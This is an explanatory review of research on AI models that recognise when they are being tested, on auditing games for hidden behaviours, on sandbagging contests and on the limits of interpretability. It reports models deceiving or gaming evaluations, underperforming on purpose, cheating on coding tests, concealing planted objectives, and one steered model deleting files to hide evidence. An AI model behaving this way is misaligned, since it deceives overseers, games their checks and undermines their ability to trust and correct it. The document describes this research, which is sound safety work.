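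Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by exaggerating the differences between that model and Claude Sonnet 4. For every possible next token, the researchers combined the two models' scores s as

amplified score = s_new + α(s_new − s_old)

If the old model gives a word a score of 1 and the new one gives it 2, setting α to 1 produces a score of 3. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier in its answers. In one scenario it wrote that someone seemed to have designed the situation to put pressure on it, while the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 did not. This suggests that the ordinary model already had some tendency to suspect a test, although the method might also amplify a mere habit of speech.

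### Warnings that models ignored in a test

On 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how OpenAI's models behave in a test and in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that they gave six models a safety test called "Respecting warnings". They then searched anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for comparable situations the same models had encountered in real work.

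All six models did worse in the test than in the real cases, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning also mentioned being in a test far more often during the test, in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of attempts depending on the model, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they noticed a test.

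Hsu and Arnesen trace the difference to what the models thought the test was measuring:

| What the model thought the test measured | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists malicious instructions (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

The wrong guess is understandable. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read, and developers train models to ignore them. A warning in the middle of a task can look like one of these planted instructions. A model that mistakes the test for one about planted instructions will ignore the warning, because that would be the way to pass such a test.

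The success rates alone do not prove that the guess caused the failures. Some warnings may have looked more suspicious than others, and a suspicious warning could lead a model both to guess wrongly and to ignore the warning, even if the guess itself had no effect. OpenAI says its experiments suggest that the models' beliefs about the test's purpose help explain the gap, but it does not claim that they explain all of it.

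Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that they could match the test cases to the real ones only approximately, and that six models are too few for broad conclusions. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret than those in programmers' actual projects, part of the gap is unrelated to whether the models recognised the test.

OpenAI still considers the test useful for comparing models, because those that scored higher in it tended to do better in real use. But the gap differed between models by up to 27 points, so developers can't correct for it by adding the same number to every score. A difference that large can also reverse a ranking. For example, a model that scores 50 percent in the test with a gap of 37 points would succeed 87 percent of the time in real use, while one that scores 60 percent with a gap of 10 points would succeed only 70 percent of the time.

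### Turning the recognition down

Developers can compare test results with real use only for situations that have already come up there. They may have no real cases of, for example, a model being in a position to hide evidence of fraud. With white-box access, they can instead suppress the internal signs that the model has recognised the test, then rerun it. If this works, it gives an estimate of b, the rate of misbehaviour when the model does not classify its situation as a test.

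Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it:

1. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. For example, they recorded the activations for a sentence about an AI in a simulated test conversation and subtracted those for a sentence about an AI in an ordinary conversation.
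2. They steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.
3. They counted how often the model mentioned a test and how often it took a harmful action.
4. As a control, they did the same with ten randomly chosen features.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unchanged model | Harmful actions, unchanged model | Harmful actions, after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented office scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
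| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the office scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also led to harmful actions. The highest rate was 8 to 9 percent, and most were between 0 and 5 percent. By the rule of three, 100 prompts with no harmful actions are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, so the highest rates are too large to attribute to chance. The ten random features produced no harmful actions in roughly 1,000 attempts. But the 8 to 9 percent figure may overstate the effect, since picking out the largest of 14 results tends to exaggerate it.

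In one scenario, the emails showed that the model had been passing its company's techniques to students, and a maintenance window let it delete the files without leaving a record. The unchanged model refused to delete them and said it would be open about its situation. When researchers suppressed the direction for "test rather than conversation", the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognising the test may have influenced the original refusal, even though the model had not mentioned a test.

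Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but found evidence that the rest of the improvement was real. Even with the most effective directions suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 took harmful actions less often than an unchanged Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 took them in about 11 percent of the office scenarios and over 40 percent of the sabotage scenarios. Suppression had a much stronger effect on a version from earlier in Sonnet 4.5's training, which in some cases then behaved worse than Sonnet 4. The later training had therefore improved the model in some way that did not depend on recognising tests.

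Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reached a similar view without examining the model's internals. The model had also improved in parts of the assessment where everything it was shown could also have appeared in real use, and where it could not have known it was being tested.

### What else the suppression may change

The main objection is that steering may change more than awareness. A direction might combine recognition of tests with something like ethical caution, so suppressing it would reduce both. Anthropic could not rule this out, but its researchers thought it less likely because the prompts they used to find four of the directions did not mention good or bad conduct, and the text that activated the ten features had no obvious connection to ethics.

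Suspicion is harder to separate. A model that treats less of what it reads as "fake or suspicious" will notice fewer tests, but it may also be easier to deceive in real life, for instance with a forged instruction from a manager. Results from a further experiment with longer simulated conversations are consistent with this explanation. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious" feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour, mostly because the model went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios. It did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own. If the suppression mainly removed a healthy wariness, the steered model would misbehave more often than the unsteered model does in real use, and the result would overstate b.

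Steering can also make a model less competent. In the scenario with the deleted files, the steered model deleted them without writing any reasoning about whether to do so, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have damaged its reasoning or made it carry out every action the situation offered. The random features are only a partial check on this, because the researchers matched their strength to that of the ten labelled features but not to that of the four directions from pairs of prompts, one of which produced this example. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that did not make the model incoherent.

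Anthropic then checked whether the features matter when nobody interferes with the model. It ran the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 office prompts and looked only at the attempts that did not mention a test. Four of the features predicted which of these attempts ended well and which ended badly, but only slightly better than chance. So the features probably play some role in ordinary behaviour, but they explain very little of why some attempts go wrong.

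Even if recognising a test does change a model's behaviour, the model may not be trying to deceive its testers. Anthropic notes that the thought of a test might remind a model of its principles. In either case, the developer cannot rely on the test to show how the model will behave in use.

### The same check on later models

Anthropic later repeated the experiment on a model that followed Claude Opus 4.5, and *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the result from that model's system card. This time one direction, for "test rather than conversation", had a much larger effect than the others or the random controls. Suppressing it led to fewer remarks about tests and a moderate increase in misbehaviour. The steered model behaved worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 do without steering, but better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ivanov thinks that Anthropic strongly underestimates how well its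 models recognise tests without saying so.

If he is right, suppressing a few known directions could leave most of the recognition in place, so a small effect would be only weakly reassuring. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 gives this worry some support. Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, and that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. It adds that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

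According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that existing ways of measuring this are imperfect.

The concern applies to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of tests, even when it doesn't say so. Because GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness, he expects future versions to recognise tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course.

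### Making tests harder to recognise

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic, so that the system recognises fewer of them. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used a filter to reject the least plausible messages from its automated tester. Without the filter, the model's scores for evaluation awareness were about 25 percent higher. Some scenarios cannot be made realistic enough. Anthropic withheld the full results of three tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Its explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that the model's output had often identified these scenarios as tests, and Anthropic assumed that the model usually recognised them even when its output did not mention it.

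Newer tests start from real records of Anthropic's internal work and run on realistic computer systems. But newer models may recognise a test that older models did not, because more capable models detect smaller inconsistencies. Developers therefore have to keep improving their tests just to keep them equally informative.

Replaying real tasks avoids much of this difficulty, because nobody has to invent the situation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that OpenAI's models show signs of recognising a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, which is not true of traditional tests. In the formula above, q is then close to r, so awareness should cause little error. The paper also compares its forecasts with the rates observed after release, for kinds of misbehaviour that had become at least 1.5 times more or less common. The replays came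 closer to the true rate than the previous model's record did in 8 of 11 cases, and closer than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 comparisons. Chance alone would put the replays ahead in 8 or more of 11 cases about 11 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

Replays also produce a rate that people can interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. Steering cannot produce such a rate because it tests an altered model in an invented situation.

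But ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to do something drastic. If one task in a million involves an opportunity to destroy evidence, a replay of 100,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Contrived scenarios are the practical way to test for such behaviour, but models recognise them most easily. Suppression is most useful in these scenarios, as a check on whether a perfect score depends on the model noticing the test.

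Outside testers can rarely use either method without the developer's help. Suppression requires white-box access, and OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders generally cannot see real conversations for privacy reasons.

*A framework for eval awareness* discusses another approach, which is to train models to disregard the fact that they are in a test. If this worked, a model would behave the same way whether or not it recognised a test, so it would no longer matter how many tests it recognised. But this would be difficult to check, because developers would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a situation it did not think was a test.

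Monitoring a model in use gives developers that kind of comparison. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave a small number of staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, and before restoring it in limited form, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring that follows a whole task. This approach suits mistakes that people can reverse, because staff were exposed to the failures before these safeguards were in place.

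A model may also act differently because it knows it is being monitored. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment in which researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. Most of the ten were small or older models, and a deployed model would usually have to work out whether it was being monitored rather than being told.

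## Finding hidden behaviour with and without access to the internals

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. The first group knows the answer, so it can check the second group's report. Researchers can also let some investigators only talk to the model, and let others also use a tool that reads its activations. If everything else is equal, the difference in their success shows what the tool adds. This makes auditing games the most direct comparison between interpretability and behavioural testing.

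### From human teams to agents

Marks, Treutlein and others (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process instead of what its developers wanted (reward hacking), and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This shows that an audit can work, but not how often, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. Researchers also cannot repeat the exercise with the same people, who now know the answer.

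Software agents can start each run with no memory of earlier runs. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, and Anthropic used it in the safety assessment of Claude 4.

### How AuditBench hides a behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted enough models to compare many tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. For example, some models flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The researchers made the models in three steps:

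1. Plant the behaviour. Half the models trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half trained on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had seen the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. All 56 models receive an instruction that they are PRISM-4, which does not mention the behaviour.
2. Collect confessions by attacking a model that plays PRISM-4, and have another model rewrite the answers so that they reveal nothing.
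3. Train against confession. Half the models learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half also received the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made them confess less often.

Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession gives 56 models.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to 10 possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

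This score is generous because the agent gets ten guesses, and a company would have to follow up the nine wrong ones. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Where the black-box lead comes from

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
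| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. The agent can also have the model write what a user might say next, or prefill its answer by supplying the first few words. These black-box tools helped only when a second model generated many varied prompts. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model generates scenarios and plays them out with the model under test.

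Most of the best tool's lead comes from its results on the models trained on documents. With text completion and a helper, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6 percent of runs on the document-trained models that had only imitated rewritten answers, and in 82.6 percent on those that had also learned from the confessions. The tool's 58.0 percent success rate is an average over four equal groups, so its success on the models trained from demonstrations must have averaged about 31 percent. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 will readily continue another one, so text completion suits these models well.

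The white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which reads an activation from the middle of the network as if it were the last one and lists the words it points to. Their average success also depended on how the researchers had made the model:

| Behaviour planted with | Trained against confession with | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
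|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten answers | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Demonstrations | Rewritten answers | About 34% for both |
| Documents | Rewritten answers and confessions to avoid | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Rewritten answers and confessions to avoid | 3.8 points worse |

Averaged over all the models, these gains and losses roughly cancel out. But steering towards honesty did badly enough to lower the average considerably, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 3 points better than chat alone. Activation oracles and a form of steering based on prefilled confessions were the strongest, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little for any group.

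A tool can be valuable for one behaviour even if its average result is poor. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs on the easiest version of the model. Sparse autoencoders raised that to 8, because they showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15. For the models that praised Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

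### When good evidence does not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues first developed their tools by checking whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's success, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap comes from agents not using a tool, or using it badly. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion without a helper, it never tried the tool. When the agent could prefill the model's answer, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

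A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs instead of 60. The summaries did help with models that deferred to users who were wrong. There the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, probably because this behaviour is easier to see over a long conversation.

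The agent may fail to draw the right conclusion even when it has the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. It is easy to check whether such features fit the idea that a model cheats on tests, but much harder to think of that idea from the features alone.

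A perfect investigator would never do worse with an extra tool, because she could ignore it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove this for an investigator who has to predict a model's yes-or-no answers:

0 ≤ best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information that the tool gives about the model's next answer beyond what the model's earlier answers and explanations give. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. If I is zero, the tool cannot help a perfect investigator. A gain of 5 percentage points requires I to be at least 0.005 nats.

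Real agents can break both limits. A misleading tool can make an agent do worse, and a tool that adds no information can still help if its output prompts the agent to ask a question it could have asked anyway. The models that were sceptical about regulation may be an example of the second case. The sparse autoencoder helped the agent find the behaviour, but the agent found it more often with black-box tools, so it did not need access to the activations.

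### Models that explain themselves and models that do not

Zhong and colleagues separated the two effects by controlling what a model reveals. They trained 720 versions of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from 10 facts. Each version learned a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. A third learned to explain their rule correctly, a third received no training in explanation, and a third learned to give a confident but false explanation based on other facts. An agent saw 10 of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

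When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them for a reason worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanation was false or missing, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how much the answer would change if one part of the input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most of these tools' output reflected which facts were in the input and their values, rather than which facts the decision depended on. Gradients came closer to measuring that dependence.

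These results help explain why black-box tools do so well in many auditing games. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained medical models to have one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They then had an agent audit 163 of these models. Without white-box tools, the agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. All three white-box tools they tried helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

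A black-box investigator can succeed partly because the model's output contains clues to the hidden behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained their models only to pick the biased answer and did not train their reasoning, so nothing discouraged the models from mentioning the bias. A model that had learned to give an innocent reason for its answer would be harder to audit this way, but Zhong and colleagues' gain of 3 to 5 points suggests that current white-box tools would make up for only a little of the lost information.

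### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This could make a dangerous model look safe enough to release. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at AISI in which one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three did not sandbag but had odd behaviours meant to confuse a second team, which had to identify the underperforming models.

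In the first phase, the investigators read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that underperformed and wrongly judging that all three honest models were underperforming. In the second phase they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Calling every model honest would have been correct for three.

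Black-box methods failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated a weaker model. An honest weak model also gives wrong answers, so the transcripts contained little to distinguish the two. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one of the models on many tests. But they also raised false alarms about honest models with habits such as using double negatives, and the investigators did not know which alarms to trust.

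The most effective method was to train a model briefly on a correct answer to one test question, which restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Investigators must be able to change the weights to do this, but the evidence is behavioural because they only compare scores before and after training. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training as a way to measure what a model can do, whether or not it was hiding anything.

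These models underperformed unless their input contained a password. A model that had worked out its own reasons for underperforming might resist such training better, but it might also reveal those reasons in its written reasoning, whereas these models could underperform without such reasoning. Taylor and colleagues tested only ten models, including five simpler ones in a practice game, and say this is too few to estimate detection rates.

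### How much depends on the auditor

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) show how much the result of an automated audit can depend on the agent that runs it. They used Petri to test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks, and a panel of three models scored each conversation from 1 to 10. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran the audit, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 for cheating. When another copy of Grok 4.5 ran it with the same instructions, the score was 4.8. Someone who saw only one of these scores could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the model.

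The researchers then gave some auditors the code of a real program to make their scenarios more realistic. This lowered the Grok auditor's scores from 4.8 to 1.3 when it tested Grok 4.5 and from 3.9 to 1.8 when it tested DeepSeek V4 Flash. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the scores were already near the bottom of the scale. Other auditors received records of how the tested model had behaved on a related benchmark. These records raised the scores for every pair of auditor and tested model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

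When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, with no records, most of the increase remained. The auditor had probably learned what a good test of cheating looks like, rather than about the model's weaknesses. The records made no clear difference when the researchers used another team's description of the behaviour. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect for two other behaviours, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to pressure from the user.

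The lower scores with real code have two plausible explanations. The code may have made the auditor worse at provoking cheating by restricting its choice of scenario. Or the models may cheat less in realistic situations, in which case the lower scores are closer to their behaviour in use. The judges rated realism higher in the two pairs where cheating fell, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

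AuditBench's comparison of tools is fair in that it tested every tool with the same agent. But the agent's success also depends on its setup, so a different agent or different instructions might change the ranking.

### From planted behaviours to real ones

Auditing games can make hidden behaviour look easier to find than it would be in a real model. Researchers usually plant the behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, training a finished model on a small range of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and others' finding that this changes only a small part of what the model represents, and that the change is often easy to read. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training might not produce such a change.

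Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that affect the result. Wang and colleagues found that 80 of the models from *Pando* scored about 14 percent lower for the quality of ordinary conversation than the original Google model. Their written reasoning was also easy to tell apart from the original's. The researchers retrained the models with a gentler method, which largely repaired the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most, so the damage may have caused some of its failures in the original study.

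For their medical models, Wang and colleagues reduced the damage by averaging the weights of the original model with those of the fine-tuned one:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

In one model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 restored some medical accuracy without making the bias less frequent. However, there is no simple correction for the effect on audits. Among the models with the racial bias, a tool that read their activations found more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy. Among the models with the gender bias, it found less in those that were better at conversation. These are correlations, and something else about the training may explain both.

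Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train models specifically to resist their tools. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on models that the company had trained to sabotage it but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either of the two harmless models. Random guessing would sort five models correctly about 3 percent of the time. The investigators in the AISI contest also had five models and did much worse, probably in large part because the other team had tried to fool them.

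Nobody knows which of these games most resembles a commercial model with an undiscovered fault. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether a tool that works on planted behaviours will also work on natural ones.

### Whether the black-box lead will last

Black-box tools may keep their lead, partly because they can show the investigator the behaviour itself. If a model praises everyone who claims to work at Anthropic, a few conversations can confirm it. Activations give only a clue, which the investigator still has to interpret and check by talking to the model. Better language models should also make black-box tools more effective, so white-box tools have to improve just to keep up.

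Better agents should make white-box tools more useful too, since the agent in AuditBench often had useful evidence and failed to act on it. But stronger agents may not be enough, because the agents in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments were much more capable and the tools still did not help them.

The strongest evidence against a lasting lead comes from natural-language autoencoders, which AuditBench did not include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to agents investigating the reward-hacking model from the 2025 game with human teams. These agents found the root cause of its misbehaviour more often than agents with the comparison tools. They could do so even without the data that had taught the model to misbehave, which earlier work had relied on. This would help an auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data.

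*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that the agents found the cause but argues against calling the tool's output an explanation, because that word implies a connection to the truth that the descriptions need not have. The objection matters more in a real audit, where the investigator needs separate evidence, than in an auditing game, where researchers can check the final answer against what they planted.

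The result also comes from a single model. The study that created this model introduced the idea of planting behaviours with documents, and models trained this way were easier to audit in AuditBench. A harder test would use the AuditBench models trained on demonstrations of the hidden behaviour and on examples of confessions to avoid. The agent found the hidden behaviour in 22.2 percent of runs on these models, averaged over all the tools, and no black-box or white-box tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

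## Showing that a dangerous behaviour is absent

Investigators in an auditing game know that someone has probably planted a fault in the model. A company about to release a model does not know whether it has a fault, and usually wants to conclude that the model will not do something dangerous, such as sabotage its users' work. If an audit finds nothing, the behaviour may be absent, or the auditors may have missed it.

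### One example or every case

An auditor can show that a model has a fault with a single conversation in which it misbehaves, and other people can rerun that conversation to check. Proving that the model never misbehaves would mean showing that it behaves well in every conversation it might have. Tests cover only a sample of these. When no failures are found, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but only for conditions like those of the sample.

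A Redwood Research project shows that that ceiling may mean little once someone goes looking for failures. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie describes the project in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). The researchers wanted a classifier that would almost never miss a description of an injury, so they spent months training it on passages that had fooled it. The share of injuries it missed in ordinary test data fell about 800-fold, from 2.5 percent to 0.003 percent. But the time a person with the team's search tool needed to find a new passage that fooled it only doubled, from 13 minutes to 26.

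Interpretability may be better suited to this than testing, because a model's weights are finite and determine how it responds to every input. But researchers can explain only part of what the weights do, and the share they have explained is a poor guide to the danger in the rest. Suppose a harmful feature is active on one token in 10 million and accounts for all of the variation in activations on that token. If the variation is about the same on every token, the feature accounts for 0.00001 percent of the total. An explanation that captured 99.99 percent of the variation could leave out a thousand such features. Attribution graphs show what they leave unexplained as error terms, but nobody can tell from the size of an error term whether it matters.

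A dangerous plan may also not exist yet when a model is inspected. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which does not need a plan for what to do if it finds itself in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan for doing so, but may still take the chance when it comes.

### Proofs about small networks

For some networks, engineers can prove that a behaviour is absent. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every permitted input. Take a network with two neurons and two inputs, x and y, which can each be any number from 0 to 1:

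a = max(0, x − y), b = max(0, y − x), output = a + b

A tester could try a million pairs of numbers and still not be certain whether the output can exceed 1. A proof needs two cases, which together cover every possible input. If x is at least y, then b is zero and the output is x − y, which cannot exceed 1. If x is less than y, then a is zero and the output is y − x, which cannot exceed 1 either.

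Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) automated this kind of reasoning in *Reluplex* and applied it to networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons that could be on or off, which gave up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, but the program could rule out most of them without checking each one. It proved, for instance, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It found counterexamples to some other properties.

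A language model's size makes it hard to do the same, but a more basic obstacle is stating the property to be proved. "Near and approaching from the left" can be written as ranges of distances and angles, whereas no list of numerical ranges picks out the conversations in which a model deceives its user. Later tools can handle much larger image classifiers, but they usually prove only that no tiny change to one picture will alter its label.

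### Checking every feature

A looser plan for language models is to list all of a model's features and confirm that none of them is dangerous. Nanda called this enumerative safety, and Segerie thinks it is doomed. Finding a feature for guns, or for deception as in Claude 3 Sonnet, does not show that a model is dangerous. Segerie compares features to atoms, because a chemist can know how dangerous each atom is and still know little about the molecule. The abilities people worry about, such as hacking, belong to the whole model and depend on many harmless parts. Some of the danger may even lie outside the model, since a model that has learned to look up a recipe and follow it does not have the recipe in its weights.

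Segerie also expected that a company would probably discover deception in one of its models by ordinary prompting, if it discovered any. He was mostly right, since testers have found most of the misbehaviour described so far by watching what models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a partial exception, because some of its harmful actions appeared only after researchers suppressed its recognition of tests.

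In the discussion under the essay, one critic objected that nobody can foresee the uses of a breakthrough before making it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. The critic added that designing safe systems requires understanding what happens inside them. Segerie answered that the first argument "proves too much", because it would support any line of research, and that people have to compare research directions on their merits. The critic offers a fair defence of interpretability research but doesn't answer the objections to enumerative safety.

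### Nanda's case against high reliability

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards for very advanced AI, but in May 2025 he argued against this view. He wrote that its supporters point out that a deceptive model can fake its answers, but do not hold interpretability to the same standard. He first wrote the argument as a reply to Amodei's essay, then acknowledged on a closer reading that Amodei had not explicitly made so strong a claim.

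Nanda used "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he was thinking of systems far more capable than people. He expects neither tests nor interpretability to reach that level without a major breakthrough. Researchers cannot check their explanations of a model against a known account of what it computes. Models also seem to combine some tidy mechanisms with many odd rules for special cases. Nanda guesses that the tidy mechanisms produce important abilities, including deception, but he cannot be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that researchers cannot interpret it with the available tools. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but he thinks a failure to find misalignment is only weak evidence that there is none.

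If researchers could explain 99.9 percent of a model, they might avoid the problem of the unexplained remainder by running only the explained part and discarding the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Nanda finds this plausible if the standard for "explain" is strict enough. He worries that an explanation can carry over more from the model than its readers notice. The exact strength of a feature may encode something that its label omits, and rules that each make sense may do something unexpected together.

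Nanda says his pessimism is a very strong claim and that he is not that confident in it, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might make discoveries that people cannot predict. He also wants interpretability research to continue, as one of several imperfect defences. Besides monitoring with probes, which takes little compute, it could help investigators explain an alarming incident or check whether a model passed a test only because it recognised that it was being tested. Better black-box methods would be another defence. Testers could question many copies of a model separately and look for contradictions, or edit its written reasoning so that it appears to have already concluded that it is not in a test. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

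### Practical goals or full understanding

In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks and was instead choosing problems on which it could measure progress with current models. The team calls these proxy tasks because they stand in for problems with future systems that nobody can study yet. Examples include finding a goal that other researchers have planted in a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

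The team changed its approach partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but the team could not say what a somewhat smaller error was worth. It learned more once it tried the autoencoders on actual tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda used the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a guiding example for the new approach. Anthropic's researchers only partly understood how that model recognised tests, and a direction taken from one pair of prompts worked better than any sparse-autoencoder feature.

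A proxy task can measure how often a method finds something that researchers know is there. That rate helps readers judge how much to trust a test that finds nothing, but only if the planted problem resembles the one people fear. The team warns that a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by recognising explicit admissions, then fail to catch a model that lies strategically.

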